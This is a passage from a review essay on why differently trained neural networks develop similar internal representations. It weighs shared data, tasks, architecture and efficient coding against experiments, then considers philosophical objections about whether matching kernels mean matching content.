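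Ordinary training does not always remove the effects of a network's earlier training either. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small digit classifiers with different training histories that reached matching accuracy but still had different representations after 50,000 updates of the same training. Longer training might have removed the difference.

### Shared data, labels and architectures

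The simplest explanation is that researchers train similar networks on similar data. Many language models learn from overlapping text from the web, and people choose the photographs, write the captions and define the categories in image datasets. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences for human-like systems and for designs that suit existing hardware may also contribute.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied data and tasks separately. They trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and changed the proportion of training examples the two shared, from none to all. CKA generally rose with this proportion for image classifiers and language models, but not always for a variational autoencoder. Both networks' examples came from the same distribution, so its statistics alone do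 not fully explain the similarity. With enough data the particular examples should matter less, but these experiments do not show how much less.

Li and colleagues varied the task without changing the data by making pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. One network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose as the tasks overlapped more. However, the number of categories also rose, from about ten to 800, so the tasks became more detailed as well as more alike.

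In another experiment, the researchers changed how many categories two classifiers shared. This raised CKA in most cases but lowered it for two of the larger image datasets when they tested on familiar kinds of images. They suggest that the features were more spread out, but CKA ignores uniform scaling, so a larger spread alone cannot explain the drop.

The evidence on whether shared architecture explains the convergence is mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models with random weights were more similar than trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their common transformer design. In image classifiers, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found that training raised agreement after the best rotation by an average of 145 per cent in the earlier half of the layers and 494 per cent in the later half. Different similarity scores may explain part of this conflict,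 since uncorrected CKA can be high for unrelated representations. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiment, an untrained text network matched an image network no better than chance on the neighbour score. Architecture may therefore explain much of the similarity between two transformers that read the same text, but it does not explain agreement between representations of pictures and captions well.

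### What each account predicts

For each change, the table compares efficient coding in its simplest form, as a code for single inputs, with the account whose prediction differs most clearly. "None found" means that no experiment has turned up, though one may exist.

| What changes | Efficient coding predicts | Another account predicts | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger redundancy penalty, same pairs | More agreement until the code is white | Co-occurrence: no reason for more agreement | No controlled series found. Agreement fell in one LeJEPA run with twice the penalty (Balestriero and LeCun) |
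| Different positive pairs, same inputs | No change | Co-occurrence: the kernel follows the pairs | Agreement depended on the pairs (Balestriero and LeCun) |
| More shared training examples, same distribution | No change, given enough data | Shared data: more agreement | CKA usually rose (Li and colleagues) |
| More tasks, same world | No change | Shared tasks: more agreement | CKA rose even without a common task (Park) |
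| More units, same task | More room for redundancy, so possibly less agreement | Capacity: more agreement. Spare units: less, unless the weights stay small | Larger CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed more (cited by Huh and colleagues). None found that holds the function fixed during training |
| More noise in the inputs | Less whitening, and a match only if the noise is shared | Small weights: the kernel need not follow the noise | None found that measures agreement |
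| More noise in the weights | No definite change | Robustness: one kernel for each task | Proof for linear networks; nonlinear tests measured accuracy, not agreement (Braun and colleagues) |
| Different label noise, same inputs | No change | Gradient noise: the kernel changes | None found |

The experiments on pairs and tasks are the clearest evidence against efficient coding as a complete explanation, because the agreement changed while the inputs or the world stayed the same. Efficient coding could still be compatible with these results if an efficient code should keep only useful information, and the pairs and tasks determine what is useful. But the pairs and tasks would then provide most of the explanation.

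Efficient coding and the co-occurrence account are compatible if co-occurring pairs determine which features a network learns and whitening only sets the scale of those features. They predict different kernels, however, because the contrastive kernel gives more weight to features that are better preserved across a pair, and a whitened kernel does not. The compression account has a separate problem, because networks with equal code lengths can still have different internal representations.

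The most useful missing experiment would vary only the strength of the redundancy penalty, keeping the architecture, data and pairs fixed. It would also include a version that prevents collapse in a different way. The nearest existing evidence is from variational autoencoders. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites work in which encoders trained with different settings and objectives had similar representations, except in the layers that hold the mean and variance of the code. Penalties on the code act directly on those two layers, so the result suggests that such a penalty may have little effect elsewhere, although it does not isolate the effect of the penalty's strength.

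### Whether matching kernels mean matching content

Even a perfect match between kernels would not show that two networks represent the same things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they mistake a horse for a dog in poor light. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "dog or horse in poor light", and responding to the horse would not be a mistake. The cause could also be the pattern of light on the retina rather than the dog. Correlation alone does not determine which of these the state represents.

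The same problem applies to networks. Suppose that in a set of test pictures, cows always stand on grass and no other animal does. One network could detect the cows and another the grass, and their kernels could be identical on these pictures. The kernels would differ if the set included a cow on a beach. More varied pictures would expose this difference, but some ambiguities would remain, such as whether a state represents cows or the visual pattern that cows produce.

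Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends on its function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan traces that function to evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea also allows it to come from learning, which makes the idea easier to apply to networks. On these theories, to find out what a network's state represents, researchers would have to study how later parts of the network use it and how it contributes to success or failure. Murphy and Brostow used a direction carried over from a language model to push an image classifier towards the right category. Their experiments are closer to this kind of evidence than a similarity score is.

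Landau and Keren also point to the corrected similarity scores as a practical case of Fodor's problem, but this seems to confuse two questions. The correction shows whether two kernels match by more than chance, which leaves open what the matching states represent.

Similarities can nevertheless narrow down which states correspond. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe work by Schnaus and colleagues that matched picture categories to words using only the distances within each modality, without any known pairs. The resulting classifier labelled 51.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share such a structure but deny that this shows the networks have found a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that the structure could also come from the learning algorithms, the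 way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth, where all the data originate.

The objection most weakens the claim that networks converge on reality itself. Huh and colleagues can also be read as claiming only that networks learn the same statistical structure, which does not require a theory of content. Efficient coding requires even less, since it predicts statistical properties of a code without specifying what the code represents.
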